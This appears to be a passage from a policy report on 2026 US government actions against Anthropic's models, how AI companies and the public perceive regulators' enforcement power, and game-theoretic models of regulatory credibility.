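Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Fortune (2026), he said publicly that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The commitment on future models is the most valuable of the three to an overseer, because it extended the government's influence from the two models in the order to models that did not yet exist. No statute had required Anthropic to offer that.

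### Export law applied to a chatbot

The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology with military uses. One clause allows interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies. The letter also cited a regulation that lets the department, when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia, tell a single company that it needs a licence.

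Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. The department has regularly sent such letters to American chip companies to stop sales to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It does not publish these letters, and it did not publish this one. The public learned its contents from Anthropic and from reporters who obtained copies, so other developers had no official text for judging whether their models might be next.

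The law firm Mayer Brown set out the main legal doubts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The most serious is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A customer in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never the model's weights. The Commerce Department said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access and would hardly be necessary if the department already had it.

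It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology" under the regulations, which define the word as information required to develop, produce or use another item. The letter named no such item. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown does accept that the risk of misuse by foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do in cyberattacks.

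Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure in an 18 June letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires before it controls an emerging technology, and whether anyone had first invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

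One customer, the American legal-software company Legion LegalTech, did sue the government. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5, and on 23 June it asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before any reported ruling, which left the judge with little to decide. Legion could argue that the dispute isn't over because Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

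The Act would also make any future challenge harder, because it exempts most decisions made under it from the usual statute for suing federal agencies. A company would probably have to show that the department had clearly exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution, not just that it had reasoned badly.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic had already been in a dispute with another part of the government for months. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage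 military systems, or perhaps use a wartime production law to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military work. The department formalised the designation on 3 March.

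The department had relied on two procurement laws, so on 9 March Anthropic filed two suits in different courts, one for each law. In California, Judge Rita Lin had suspended the measures by late March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), finding that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism and that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". Her evidence included an email sent to Anthropic the day after the department finalised the designation. In it, the official who had written the case for the designation said the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

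The federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation in April, and on 25 September it upheld the department's decision by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

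The two results are fairly easy to reconcile. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and supply chain. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but she struck down the much broader attempt to cut Anthropic off from all federal agencies and from contractors' private business, which Anthropic said would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

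### A request to OpenAI

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6. It had shown the model to the government beforehand. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Nobody has reported a formal order. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

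General deterrence is a plausible explanation for OpenAI's agreement, since the company had just seen its closest rival lose two models overnight. But OpenAI also had friendlier relations with Washington and valuable contracts to protect, so it might have agreed to the same request in May, before the order.

### Power, risk or politics

The June order can be read as showing that the US government can stop an AI model without any AI safety law. Anthropic obeyed the same day, whereas the EU's AI Office took 22 days after gaining its powers to send its first questions. Kessler connected the order to voluntary oversight when Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward under the June executive order on voluntary previews. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the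 models".

The order also took very little capacity to enforce. Kessler's bureau says it is short of money and has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, but in June it only needed to send a letter, because Anthropic enforced the order itself. Export law can keep a model from foreigners, and in practice from everyone, but it doesn't require a developer to evaluate a model or publish anything about it, and the commitments on security came from bargaining.

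A second reading gives more weight to the legal doubts, and holds that an untested claim succeeded because disobeying it was too dangerous. The 2018 Act allows a civil penalty of $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Suppose the department had counted each foreign user as one violation, and 100,000 foreigners had kept using Fable 5. If Anthropic thought it had only a 10% chance of losing in court, its expected penalty would have been

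10% × 100,000 × $300,000 = $3 billion.

A court would probably not have allowed a penalty on that scale. But wilful violation is also a crime, for which individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. Anthropic's executives could have been 90% sure that the order was unlawful and still have had good reason to obey it.

This also helps explain why Anthropic sued over the designation but apparently not over the export order. It could challenge the designation without disobeying anyone. In June it could have obeyed the order and still sued, as Legion did on its own behalf, but a lawsuit offered little advantage in speed. Negotiation restored both models in 18 days, whereas in the designation cases one court took less than three weeks to grant Anthropic temporary relief and the other took four weeks to refuse it.

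On a third reading, the order was leverage in a political dispute and reveals little about safety oversight. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out because of the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic said other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what had alarmed officials. If the government had approved Fable 5 days before, something other than the model's safety may have changed its mind. Lin's finding about a "public example" makes that suspicion more reasonable, although it concerned a different department acting months earlier under a different law.

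Several facts count against a purely political explanation. In the same month, the administration asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to limit GPT-5.6. None of Anthropic's three reported commitments concerned military use, the subject of the Pentagon dispute. According to RUSI, Trump had also said after a G7 meeting in June that he no longer considered Anthropic a national-security threat. Kessler told Congress that the department based the order on its evaluation of the risks.

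The political dispute may explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request, but the order worked because Anthropic could not safely ignore it for even a few days, whatever Lutnick's motives were. So the government had actual enforcement power over a period of weeks. Its power to keep the models offline for a year is much less certain, because by then a judge would probably have ruled on whether using a chatbot is an export.

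### What each reading predicts

If the US government's power is as real as Kessler suggests, developers will keep showing it their models early, and losing one court case would change little, because the government would still have its contracts and other laws. Developers would not do the same for bodies without such power, which fits UK AISI's loss of access in September at the White House's request.

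If Anthropic complied mainly because it feared defying an untested claim, cooperation could weaken suddenly after a ruling against the department. It could also weaken as developers learn to verify nationality. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals. A developer that could do this reliably could obey a similar order while keeping its American customers, so the order would do it much less harm. Congress could strengthen cooperation by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department the legal power it may only have claimed to have in June.

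On the political reading, a developer's cooperation should depend on its standing with the administration, because a developer in favour could decline a preview at little risk and one out of favour would get little protection from agreeing. Developers might also become less candid with government testers. Kessler told Congress that CAISI is responsible for the assessment work, so a developer that shows the centre a weakness now has to consider whether the finding could be used to support another letter from the Commerce Secretary.

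## What AI companies and the public believe regulators can do

In October 2026, nearly four months after the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on two of Anthropic's models, the company warned prospective investors that the controls might return. The warning appeared in its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists it alongside warnings about the Pentagon's blacklist, an FTC inquiry and the White House's plan to see models before release.

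Nobody can directly observe what a company believes about a regulator, and companies often have reasons to misstate it. The available evidence is indirect and includes what companies tell investors, what they spend on politics, where they delay products and whom they hire. The public's beliefs are easier to measure with polls.

A developer that expects a fine may fix a model or postpone its launch. A voter who believes regulators are strong may trust the product more and press less for a new law, even though that belief does not change the model.

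### Warnings to investors

US securities law requires listed companies to describe the main risks to their business. Shareholders may sue if a company omits a risk that later occurs, but they are unlikely to sue over a warning about something that never happened. Lawyers therefore list nearly every risk. The risks in Anthropic's S-1 fill about 94 of some 300 pages and include human extinction (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate, but says some parts matter.

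Alphabet's annual report for 2025 warns that the company's use of AI could lead to "competitive harm, regulatory action, legal liability" and damage to its brand. Microsoft's annual report for 2023 has almost the same sentence, and Alphabet's lawyers probably borrowed it. The warning is boilerplate, so it reveals very little about what either company expects.

Elsewhere in the report, Alphabet is more specific. It names the EU AI Act and the California and New York laws on frontier models, and says that AI laws "could result in monetary penalties or other regulatory actions", but does not estimate how likely a penalty is. It adds that American state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, while the White House was prioritising deregulation. Alphabet mentions export controls, which the US government used against Anthropic a few months later, only as a general risk of doing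 business abroad.

Whether a company warns investors that something has happened or only that it could happen is often more informative than the subject of the warning. In 2021 a federal appeals court held, in a case against Alphabet, that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Lawyers therefore have a reason to write "has" when harm has occurred, and little reason to write it otherwise.

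In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta said that its ability to launch new products on time "has been and will continue to be adversely affected" by privacy compliance. Much of that compliance work comes from a settlement with the FTC, in force since 2020, which subjects Meta to regular checks by an outside assessor. Meta also reported a €1.2 billion fine from the Irish privacy regulator. It is appealing, and an Irish court has suspended the decision, but Meta says it has already taken steps to comply with the orders that came with the fine.

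The EU AI Act appears in that discussion only as one item in a long list of laws. Alphabet and Meta both filed before August 2026, when the Commission could first enforce the Act against model providers, so neither could have reported a penalty under it. This timing is a simpler explanation for the brief mention than the idea that companies learn to fear a regulator from its enforcement record, though the mention fits both.

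SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, was already under investigation when it warned investors about regulatory risks. In April, Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported that the company had told investors it might lose access to some markets because of images its chatbot Grok had produced. It had reason to worry, since Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok in January. SpaceX also named the EU, California and New York AI laws as risks, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

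SpaceX had set aside $530 million by December 2025 for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. American accounting rules generally require a company to record a loss of this kind when it considers the loss probable and can estimate its size. Recording the loss lowers reported profit, which a written warning does not, so the reserve is fairly good evidence that SpaceX expected to pay somebody. It is much weaker evidence that it expected to pay regulators, because the total covers other disputes and private plaintiffs may account for most of it.

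Anthropic's warnings concern officials' discretion more than fines under published laws. The company told investors that its views on AI could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc reports that the company listed investigations, selective application of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. It also said it might face enforcement that similarly placed rivals would not. A reasonable observer could have written the same list after the events of February and June.

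Other parts of the S-1 concern powers the government does not yet have or has not yet used. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned that future orders or laws could stop it serving customers linked to China, require new technical controls on access, and limit how it deploys models. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. The table separates these two kinds of fear.

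| Company | Powers that authorities had already used | New or untested powers |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Competition rulings and court-ordered remedies | Penalties under the EU, California and New York AI laws |
| Meta | Privacy fine and FTC settlement; EU competition decisions | Further laws on AI, privacy and younger users |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Investigations of Grok's images, with possible loss of markets | Penalties under the EU, California and New York AI laws |
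| Anthropic | Pentagon blacklist, FTC inquiry, return of export controls | New limits on customers and deployment; nationalisation |

A company may also write a disclosure with other readers in mind. Anthropic was still in court with the Pentagon when it filed, and its statement that officials might single it out was consistent with its case. It also warned that tighter rules in the West could help competitors in less regulated countries, which is both a real business risk and a standard argument against regulation. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic played down the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. A disclosure can therefore exaggerate risks or play them down, and its general warnings are the least reliable part. Details that a company could easily have left out, or that cost it money, deserve more weight.

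### Spending against AI laws

Companies and investors have spent heavily to influence AI laws. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours light national rules over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator and congressional candidate who sponsored the RAISE Act.

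The penalties in that law cannot explain spending on this scale. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 capped the penalty for a first violation at $10 million, and the version the governor signed capped it at $1 million. The fund's initial commitments could have paid the higher penalty ten times or the lower one a hundred times. Its donors were presumably more worried about the cost of complying with many state laws and about stricter laws later.

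A simple calculation shows what such spending can reveal. Campaigning against a law is worth the money if

reduction in the chance that the law passes × cost of the law > amount spent.

If spending $100 million makes a package of state laws 10 percentage points less likely to pass, it is a good investment for donors who expect those laws to cost them more than $1 billion. That cost includes compliance as well as any fines. A company that expected to ignore a law safely would have much less reason to fight it, so lobbying is some evidence that companies expect a law to change what they do. But it doesn't show whether they would obey because they fear the regulator, because their customers insist, or because they usually obey the law.

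Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, and said in its S-1 that it expects to keep backing political groups. A company that wants stricter rules presumably thinks its competitors would have to follow them, since an unenforced law would burden only the companies that chose to obey. It might also support such rules out of conviction, or because a reputation for safety attracts customers.

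Executives' statements during a lobbying campaign are weaker evidence of their beliefs about regulators than their spending is. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. He is unlikely to have changed his estimate of the law's force that much so quickly, so his first remark was probably at least partly a bargaining move.

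### Delayed launches and compliance staff

Delaying a launch costs a company revenue, so a delay should be better evidence of what the company believes about regulators than a speech. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU compared with the United States, which suggests that European rules affect release decisions. The finding does not establish which rules had this effect, or whether companies feared a penalty or needed time to prepare.

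Individual cases mostly involve privacy law. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after the Irish privacy regulator said it had not received the information it needed. Google launched it there a month later with additional privacy controls. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new Llama model from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its specific complaint was about how privacy law applies to training on Europeans' data.

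Google's delay is better evidence of fear than Meta's withholding of Llama, because a named regulator had asked Google for something and the company waited until it had dealt with the request. Meta was campaigning for looser rules at the time and gave Llama away, so withholding it from Europe cost Meta little revenue and gave European businesses a reason to complain to their governments. Meta may still have been sincerely unsure about privacy law. It later refused to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI models, but a company can have many reasons to refuse besides thinking the regulator is weak.

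Under strong assumptions, a delay can even put a lower limit on what a company believes. Suppose a developer gives up $50 million of profit to finish a safety evaluation before launching in Europe, and the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If it waits only to avoid that fine, it must think the wait reduces the chance of paying by at least

$50 million ÷ $1.5 billion ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

In practice the developer might also delay to avoid a scandal, or because it is short of computing power for European users. Each extra reason lowers the probability of a fine that can be inferred from the delay.

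Legal advice about Executive Order 14409 shows how a voluntary arrangement can affect companies' plans before any enforcement. In June 2026 the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access, and suggested that the voluntary framework might become a basis for more substantial federal oversight. TechTarget doubted that the review would be voluntary in practice for companies that hold or want federal contracts. Law firms have an interest in recommending caution, since clients blame them more for a missed risk than for an unnecessary precaution. Here the caution was sensible, because the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days after the order.

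Even people who expected government intervention could misjudge how long it would last. Four days after Anthropic took its models offline, the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that buyers should have seen the regulatory risk coming. He also expected Anthropic and the government to reconcile within 48 hours, but the government kept Fable 5 offline for another two weeks.

Hiring is more ambiguous evidence of how powerful companies think regulators are. Meta told investors that privacy compliance requires continuing investment in staff and technical infrastructure, and that moving resources into it has harmed other projects. This suggests that Meta does not consider the FTC powerless, but Meta was describing obligations that the FTC had already imposed. The spending is therefore weak evidence of how much Meta fears an AI regulator that has never fined anyone.

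Broader surveys of compliance staff measure companies' work on AI governance better than their beliefs about regulators. In 2025 the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI-governance professionals, and the software company Credo AI reported that 77% of the organisations they surveyed were working on AI governance. Most such organisations use AI rather than build frontier models, and a business can set up a governance team to reassure its clients rather than because it fears regulators. To measure perceived enforcement power, a survey would have to ask compliance staff at the leading developers how likely they think a fine is and how large it would be. Few would answer candidly, because a written estimate that the company would probably get away with a violation would be very damaging in court.

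### What people know about AI rules

The broadest evidence on public opinion comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It used representative online panels and ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025. According to IT Brief Australia, 70% of respondents thought AI regulation necessary, and only 43% thought current laws adequate.

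Answers varied greatly between countries. The table draws on national summaries published by KPMG (2025), the accounting firm that worked with the University of Melbourne on the survey.

| Country | Think AI regulation is needed | Aware of AI rules or policies in their country | Think current safeguards are sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 63% | 49% | 69% |
| Australia | 77% | 10% | 30% |
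| New Zealand | 81% | 6% | 23% |

Melbourne Business School reports that 30% of Australian respondents believed "current laws, regulation and safeguards are adequate to make AI use safe", and 90% were unaware of any "policies, regulation, or law" on AI in Australia. Neither Australia nor New Zealand had a general AI law at the time, so respondents who knew of no such law were correct. But the question also covered policies, and Australia had some, including a voluntary safety standard. China had required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, yet about half of respondents there knew of no AI rules.

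Many people also think safeguards are adequate without knowing of any AI rules. In Australia, 30% thought safeguards were adequate, but only 10% knew of any AI rules. Even if all of that 10% thought safeguards were adequate, another 20% of Australians, two-thirds of those satisfied, thought so without knowing of any rules. The same calculation gives at least 17% of New Zealanders, about three-quarters of those satisfied there, and at least 20% of Chinese respondents.

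Some of these people may have been thinking of consumer law, or of the companies' own safeguards, which the question seems to allow. Others probably agreed without much thought, as survey respondents often do. The result still suggests that people can be satisfied with regulation without knowing anything about it. In China, respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise the state, and online panels tend to miss poorer and rural people.

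When asked who should regulate AI, 80% of Australians surveyed expected oversight by the government and existing regulators, 77% favoured regulation shared with industry, and 76% wanted international laws. These answers show what people want, but not whether they think any of these bodies can do the job.

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries which powers they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country and 47% did not. The EU's higher rating matches its lead in published AI law, but most respondents had probably never heard of its AI Office, so they may have been judging the three powers in general. By June 2026 the US government, though less trusted than the EU, had taken two leading models offline, which the EU had not done.

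All these surveys took place before that order and the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers. After a year of well-publicised incidents, people may now know considerably more about AI regulation.

### A voluntary preview that sounded compulsory

Executive Order 14409 lets developers choose whether to take part in its preview and sets 30 days as the maximum, but some outlets described the preview as a mandatory 30-day review. NOTUS, a Washington news site, quoted the line saying that the order should not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing, so a reporter who read the full text could have avoided the mistake.

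More careful coverage was also imprecise. The Next Web correctly called the final arrangement voluntary, but wrote that it asks companies to submit models 30 days before release, when 30 days is the maximum.

Reporters also disagreed about the earlier draft that Trump had declined to sign in May. The Next Web reported that it would have created a mandatory 90-day review, but the IAPP described that review as voluntary too. The draft might explain some of the confusion over the final order, since readers who had heard that the draft was mandatory could easily assume that the final order kept a shorter mandatory review.

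The mistake hardly matters for the largest developers, because their lawyers read the order and some of their staff discussed it with officials. A small start-up without a policy team might believe the headline and prepare for a review it doesn't need. The mistake matters most for the public, because someone who believes the government inspects every powerful model for a month has less reason to ask for a law requiring it. That person may also blame the government more than the developer when a model causes harm.

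The public's belief can affect companies through their customers. TechTarget pointed out that a developer that stays out of the preview may have to explain its decision to buyers and tell them how it manages risk on its own. If enough buyers expect participation, developers will face some pressure to join that the order itself does not impose. In the Melbourne survey, 83% of Australians said they would be more willing to trust AI systems that came with assurances, such as adherence to international standards.

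A government test is valuable to a developer even when the testers cannot stop a release. A company can mention in its publicity that UK AISI examined a model, and many readers will take this as approval. Few customers will have read the institute's statement that it does not designate any system as safe.

### The example of dietary supplements

Research on dietary supplements shows how false reassurance can arise. American companies have been able to sell vitamins, herbs and similar products without government approval since 1994. In a 2002 Harris Interactive poll of about a thousand American adults, 59% believed that a government agency such as the FDA had to approve supplements before sale. Doctors made the same mistake less often. Bimal Ashar and colleagues tested 335 physicians in a 2007 study, and about a third did not know that supplements needed no approval.

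People seem to have applied what they knew about medicines to supplements, which look similar and sit on nearby shelves. Supplement makers that claim a health benefit must often state on the label that the FDA has not evaluated the claim, but a 2015 review by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found that such disclaimers do not reliably inform consumers.

People also overestimate what approval means where it does exist. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin reported in 2011 that 39% of Americans they surveyed thought the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% thought it approved only drugs without serious side effects. People could make the same mistake about an AI safety institute's test. The testers may report that they found several weaknesses and ran out of time, while the public remembers only that the government tested the model.

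This mistake could be less common for AI than for supplements. Supplements resemble a product that the government does approve, whereas a chatbot most resembles a search engine or a phone app, which few people think officials test before release. Journalists covering AI also often stress that regulators have not kept up with the technology.

Polls about AI testing have often asked what people want. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about seven in ten Americans wanted independent experts to run safety tests on AI, but this doesn't show how many think such tests are already required. The Melbourne survey's question about adequacy doesn't show this either, because a person can believe that the government approves chatbots but does it badly.

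### Which way the mistakes run

The largest developers probably do not overestimate the power of the specialised AI regulators by much. They can look up how many staff the AI Office has and how many fines it has imposed, and they tell investors only that penalties under AI laws are possible. This evidence is indirect, though, because a company that expected a large fine would tell investors much the same thing as one that expected none. Smaller firms rely more on headlines and cautious advisers, so they are more likely to overestimate the regulators.

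Developers seem to have underestimated the US government's power before June 2026. Alphabet's account of AI law stressed deregulation in Washington, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 after officials had reportedly approved it, with no sign that it expected to lose the model three days later. By October, Anthropic was warning investors that the government's controls could return. Developers may now be overestimating how long that power will last, since it might not survive a court challenge.

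The public misjudges regulators in both directions. Most people in the countries surveyed doubt that current laws are adequate, and many don't know about rules that already exist, so they may underestimate regulators in places such as China and the EU. A smaller group is satisfied with current protections but cannot name them. The survey figures support both findings fairly well for early 2025.

It is much less certain whether people think governments approve AI models before release. Based on the supplement research, a reasonable guess is that a large minority do, at least in countries where news reports mention government testing. Pollsters could find out by adapting Harris's question about vitamins to chatbots.

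## Whether a threat works without being carried out

The AI Office has never fined a developer, so any fear developers have of it rests on what they think it would do. Game theorists have shown that companies may obey a regulator that has never punished anyone if they see even a small chance that it is serious about enforcement, but ignoring a single violation can end this effect. Studies of real regulators give less support to empty threats, because the warnings and rare fines that changed conduct mostly had actual enforcement behind them.

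### The commitment problem

A regulator wants companies to believe that breaking a rule will lead to punishment. Once a company has broken one, the harm is done, and punishing the company takes staff time, money and political goodwill. A regulator that considered only that case might not punish it, and a company that foresees this will ignore the threat. Economists call this a commitment problem because the regulator would gain from binding itself in advance to punish, but nothing forces it to follow through. The problem is severe for the European Commission, since its first AI fine would probably fall on an American company and anger the White House.

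The standard model is a game devised by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which a chain store faces one newcomer after another in its local markets and can fight each with a price war that hurts both sides. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, set out payoffs for the game that also fit a regulator facing a series of companies. A company gets 0 if it complies, 0.5 if it breaks the rule and escapes punishment, and −0.5 if the regulator punishes it. The regulator gets 2 when a company complies, 0 when it lets a violation go, and −1 when it punishes one. The regulator much prefers compliance, but after a violation it does better by doing nothing. The company can work this out, so it breaks the rule.

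Selten showed that a regulator dealing with 20 companies in turn could not frighten the other 19 by punishing the first, if everyone is rational and knows everyone else's payoffs. When the 20th company breaks the rule, there is nobody left to frighten, so the regulator lets it go. Everyone can foresee that, so punishing the 19th company would not influence the 20th, and the regulator lets the 19th go too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier company. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this is strange, because even if the chain store in Selten's example had fought every newcomer so far, the next one would still expect it to give in.

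### How a little doubt makes a threat credible

Selten's result depends on everyone being certain that punishing leaves the regulator worse off. Kreps and Wilson dropped that assumption and allowed a small chance that the chain store benefits from fighting, perhaps because its managers enjoy being tough. A regulator could similarly benefit from punishing if its officials built their careers on big cases. An elected state attorney general might benefit by winning votes for suing technology companies.

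A weak regulator now has a reason to imitate a firm one. If it lets a violation go, it reveals its weakness, and every later company will take advantage. While many companies are still to come, punishing the violation is worth the loss because it keeps them thinking the regulator might be firm. Companies understand that even a weak regulator would punish them at this stage, so they comply, and the regulator never has to punish anyone.

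A threat can deter companies even if the enforcer is unlikely to be firm. In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, with the company payoffs given above, a 10% chance of firmness deters every company until only three remain. With 100 companies, the first 97 would comply without seeing anyone punished.

The threat deters fewer companies when they have more to gain from a violation and less to lose from punishment. If a company gained 0.9 from an unpunished violation and lost only 0.1 from a punished one, then by the same formula the threat would fail for the last 21 companies instead of the last three. A developer racing a rival to release a model may be in that position.

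Milgrom and Roberts independently built a similar model. They found that a reputation is worth more, and justifies larger losses, the more often its owner expects to use it. As the initial doubt shrinks towards zero, fights become extremely rare, but the chance that the threat deters a newcomer does not fall to zero. In theory, then, a threat can be a strong deterrent even if it has never been carried out.

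These reputations are also fragile. In Kreps and Wilson's model, newcomers treat a single surrender as proof of weakness and never change their minds. The two economists admit this assumption is somewhat arbitrary, but a surrender has to damage the reputation badly or a weak player would have no reason to fight. In other theorists' models, Selten's paradox returns when outsiders observe a commitment imperfectly, so the reassuring half of the result also depends on the details of the model.

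### What one ignored violation does

A simpler example shows how quickly belief can fall. A company would gain 100 by breaking a rule, and the fine is 1,000. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the regulator is firm. A firm regulator punishes 90% of violations and a weak one punishes none. The expected penalty is

20% × 90% × 1,000 = 180,

so the company complies.

Now suppose a rival stands to gain 250. It breaks the rule, since 250 is more than 180, and nothing happens to it. A firm regulator would let a violation go only 10% of the time, while a weak one always would. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the regulator is firm falls to

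(20% × 10%) ÷ (20% × 10% + 80% × 100%) ≈ 2.4%.

The expected penalty falls to about 22. The first company will now break the rule, and so will any other company that would gain more than 22. The company with the most to gain has in effect tested the regulator, and the others can use the result.

A visible fine, by contrast, raises the expected penalty to 900. A weak regulator never punishes anyone in this example, so one fine proves that the regulator is firm. In reality, even weak regulators punish somebody occasionally, so the table adds a version in which a weak regulator punishes 10% of violations.

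| What the company has seen | Expected penalty if a weak regulator never punishes | Expected penalty if a weak regulator punishes 10% of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 180 | 260 |
| One violation ignored | 22 | 122 |
| One violation fined | 900 | 654 |

In the second version, the company still complies after seeing an ignored violation, because 122 is more than 100. Most of that 122 comes from punishment that even a weak regulator would impose. A modest amount of routine enforcement can therefore prevent the collapse in compliance that occurs when a regulator relies on reputation alone.

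A regulator that has not acted also keeps some credibility for a while, because a company cannot immediately tell whether it is ignoring a violation or investigating slowly. Suppose a firm regulator takes more than a year to act in half of the cases it eventually punishes, and a weak regulator never punishes. After a year without action, the chance that the regulator is firm falls only to 12%, and the expected penalty falls to about 109, which is still just enough to make the company comply. The Commission has at least five years to impose an AI fine, so its silence over the summer's incidents should not yet have reduced its credibility much.

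### Cheap talk, costly signals and the ladder of sanctions

A weak regulator can issue a press release promising "robust enforcement" as easily as a firm one. Both kinds would issue it, so in the example a company that reads it should still think there is a 20% chance that the regulator is firm. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still convey information when the two sides want some of the same things. For example, a company that wants to obey will listen to a regulator that explains which safety documents it intends to check first. But cheap talk does little to persuade a company that hopes to break the rules without being punished.

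A costly signal is convincing because weak regulators seldom send it. Suppose 60% of firm regulators would commit a fifth of their budget to one difficult case, but only 5% of weak ones would. A company that saw a regulator do this should raise its estimate of the probability that the regulator is firm from 20% to 75%, and its expected penalty from 180 to 675, even before the regulator had won anything. The AI Office would send such a signal by demanding a model's weights and assigning its scarce engineers to test them. A letter would be a weaker signal because it takes far fewer resources. A spokesman's public warning about recalls falls in between, since the Commission would be embarrassed if it kept repeating the warning and did nothing.

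Regulators can make their threats more believable by having several sanctions of increasing severity. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the best-known version of this approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their pyramid of sanctions starts with persuasion and rises through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and then revoking a company's licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when it starts cooperating. Most cases should be resolved by persuasion, because companies know that refusing will bring harsher sanctions.

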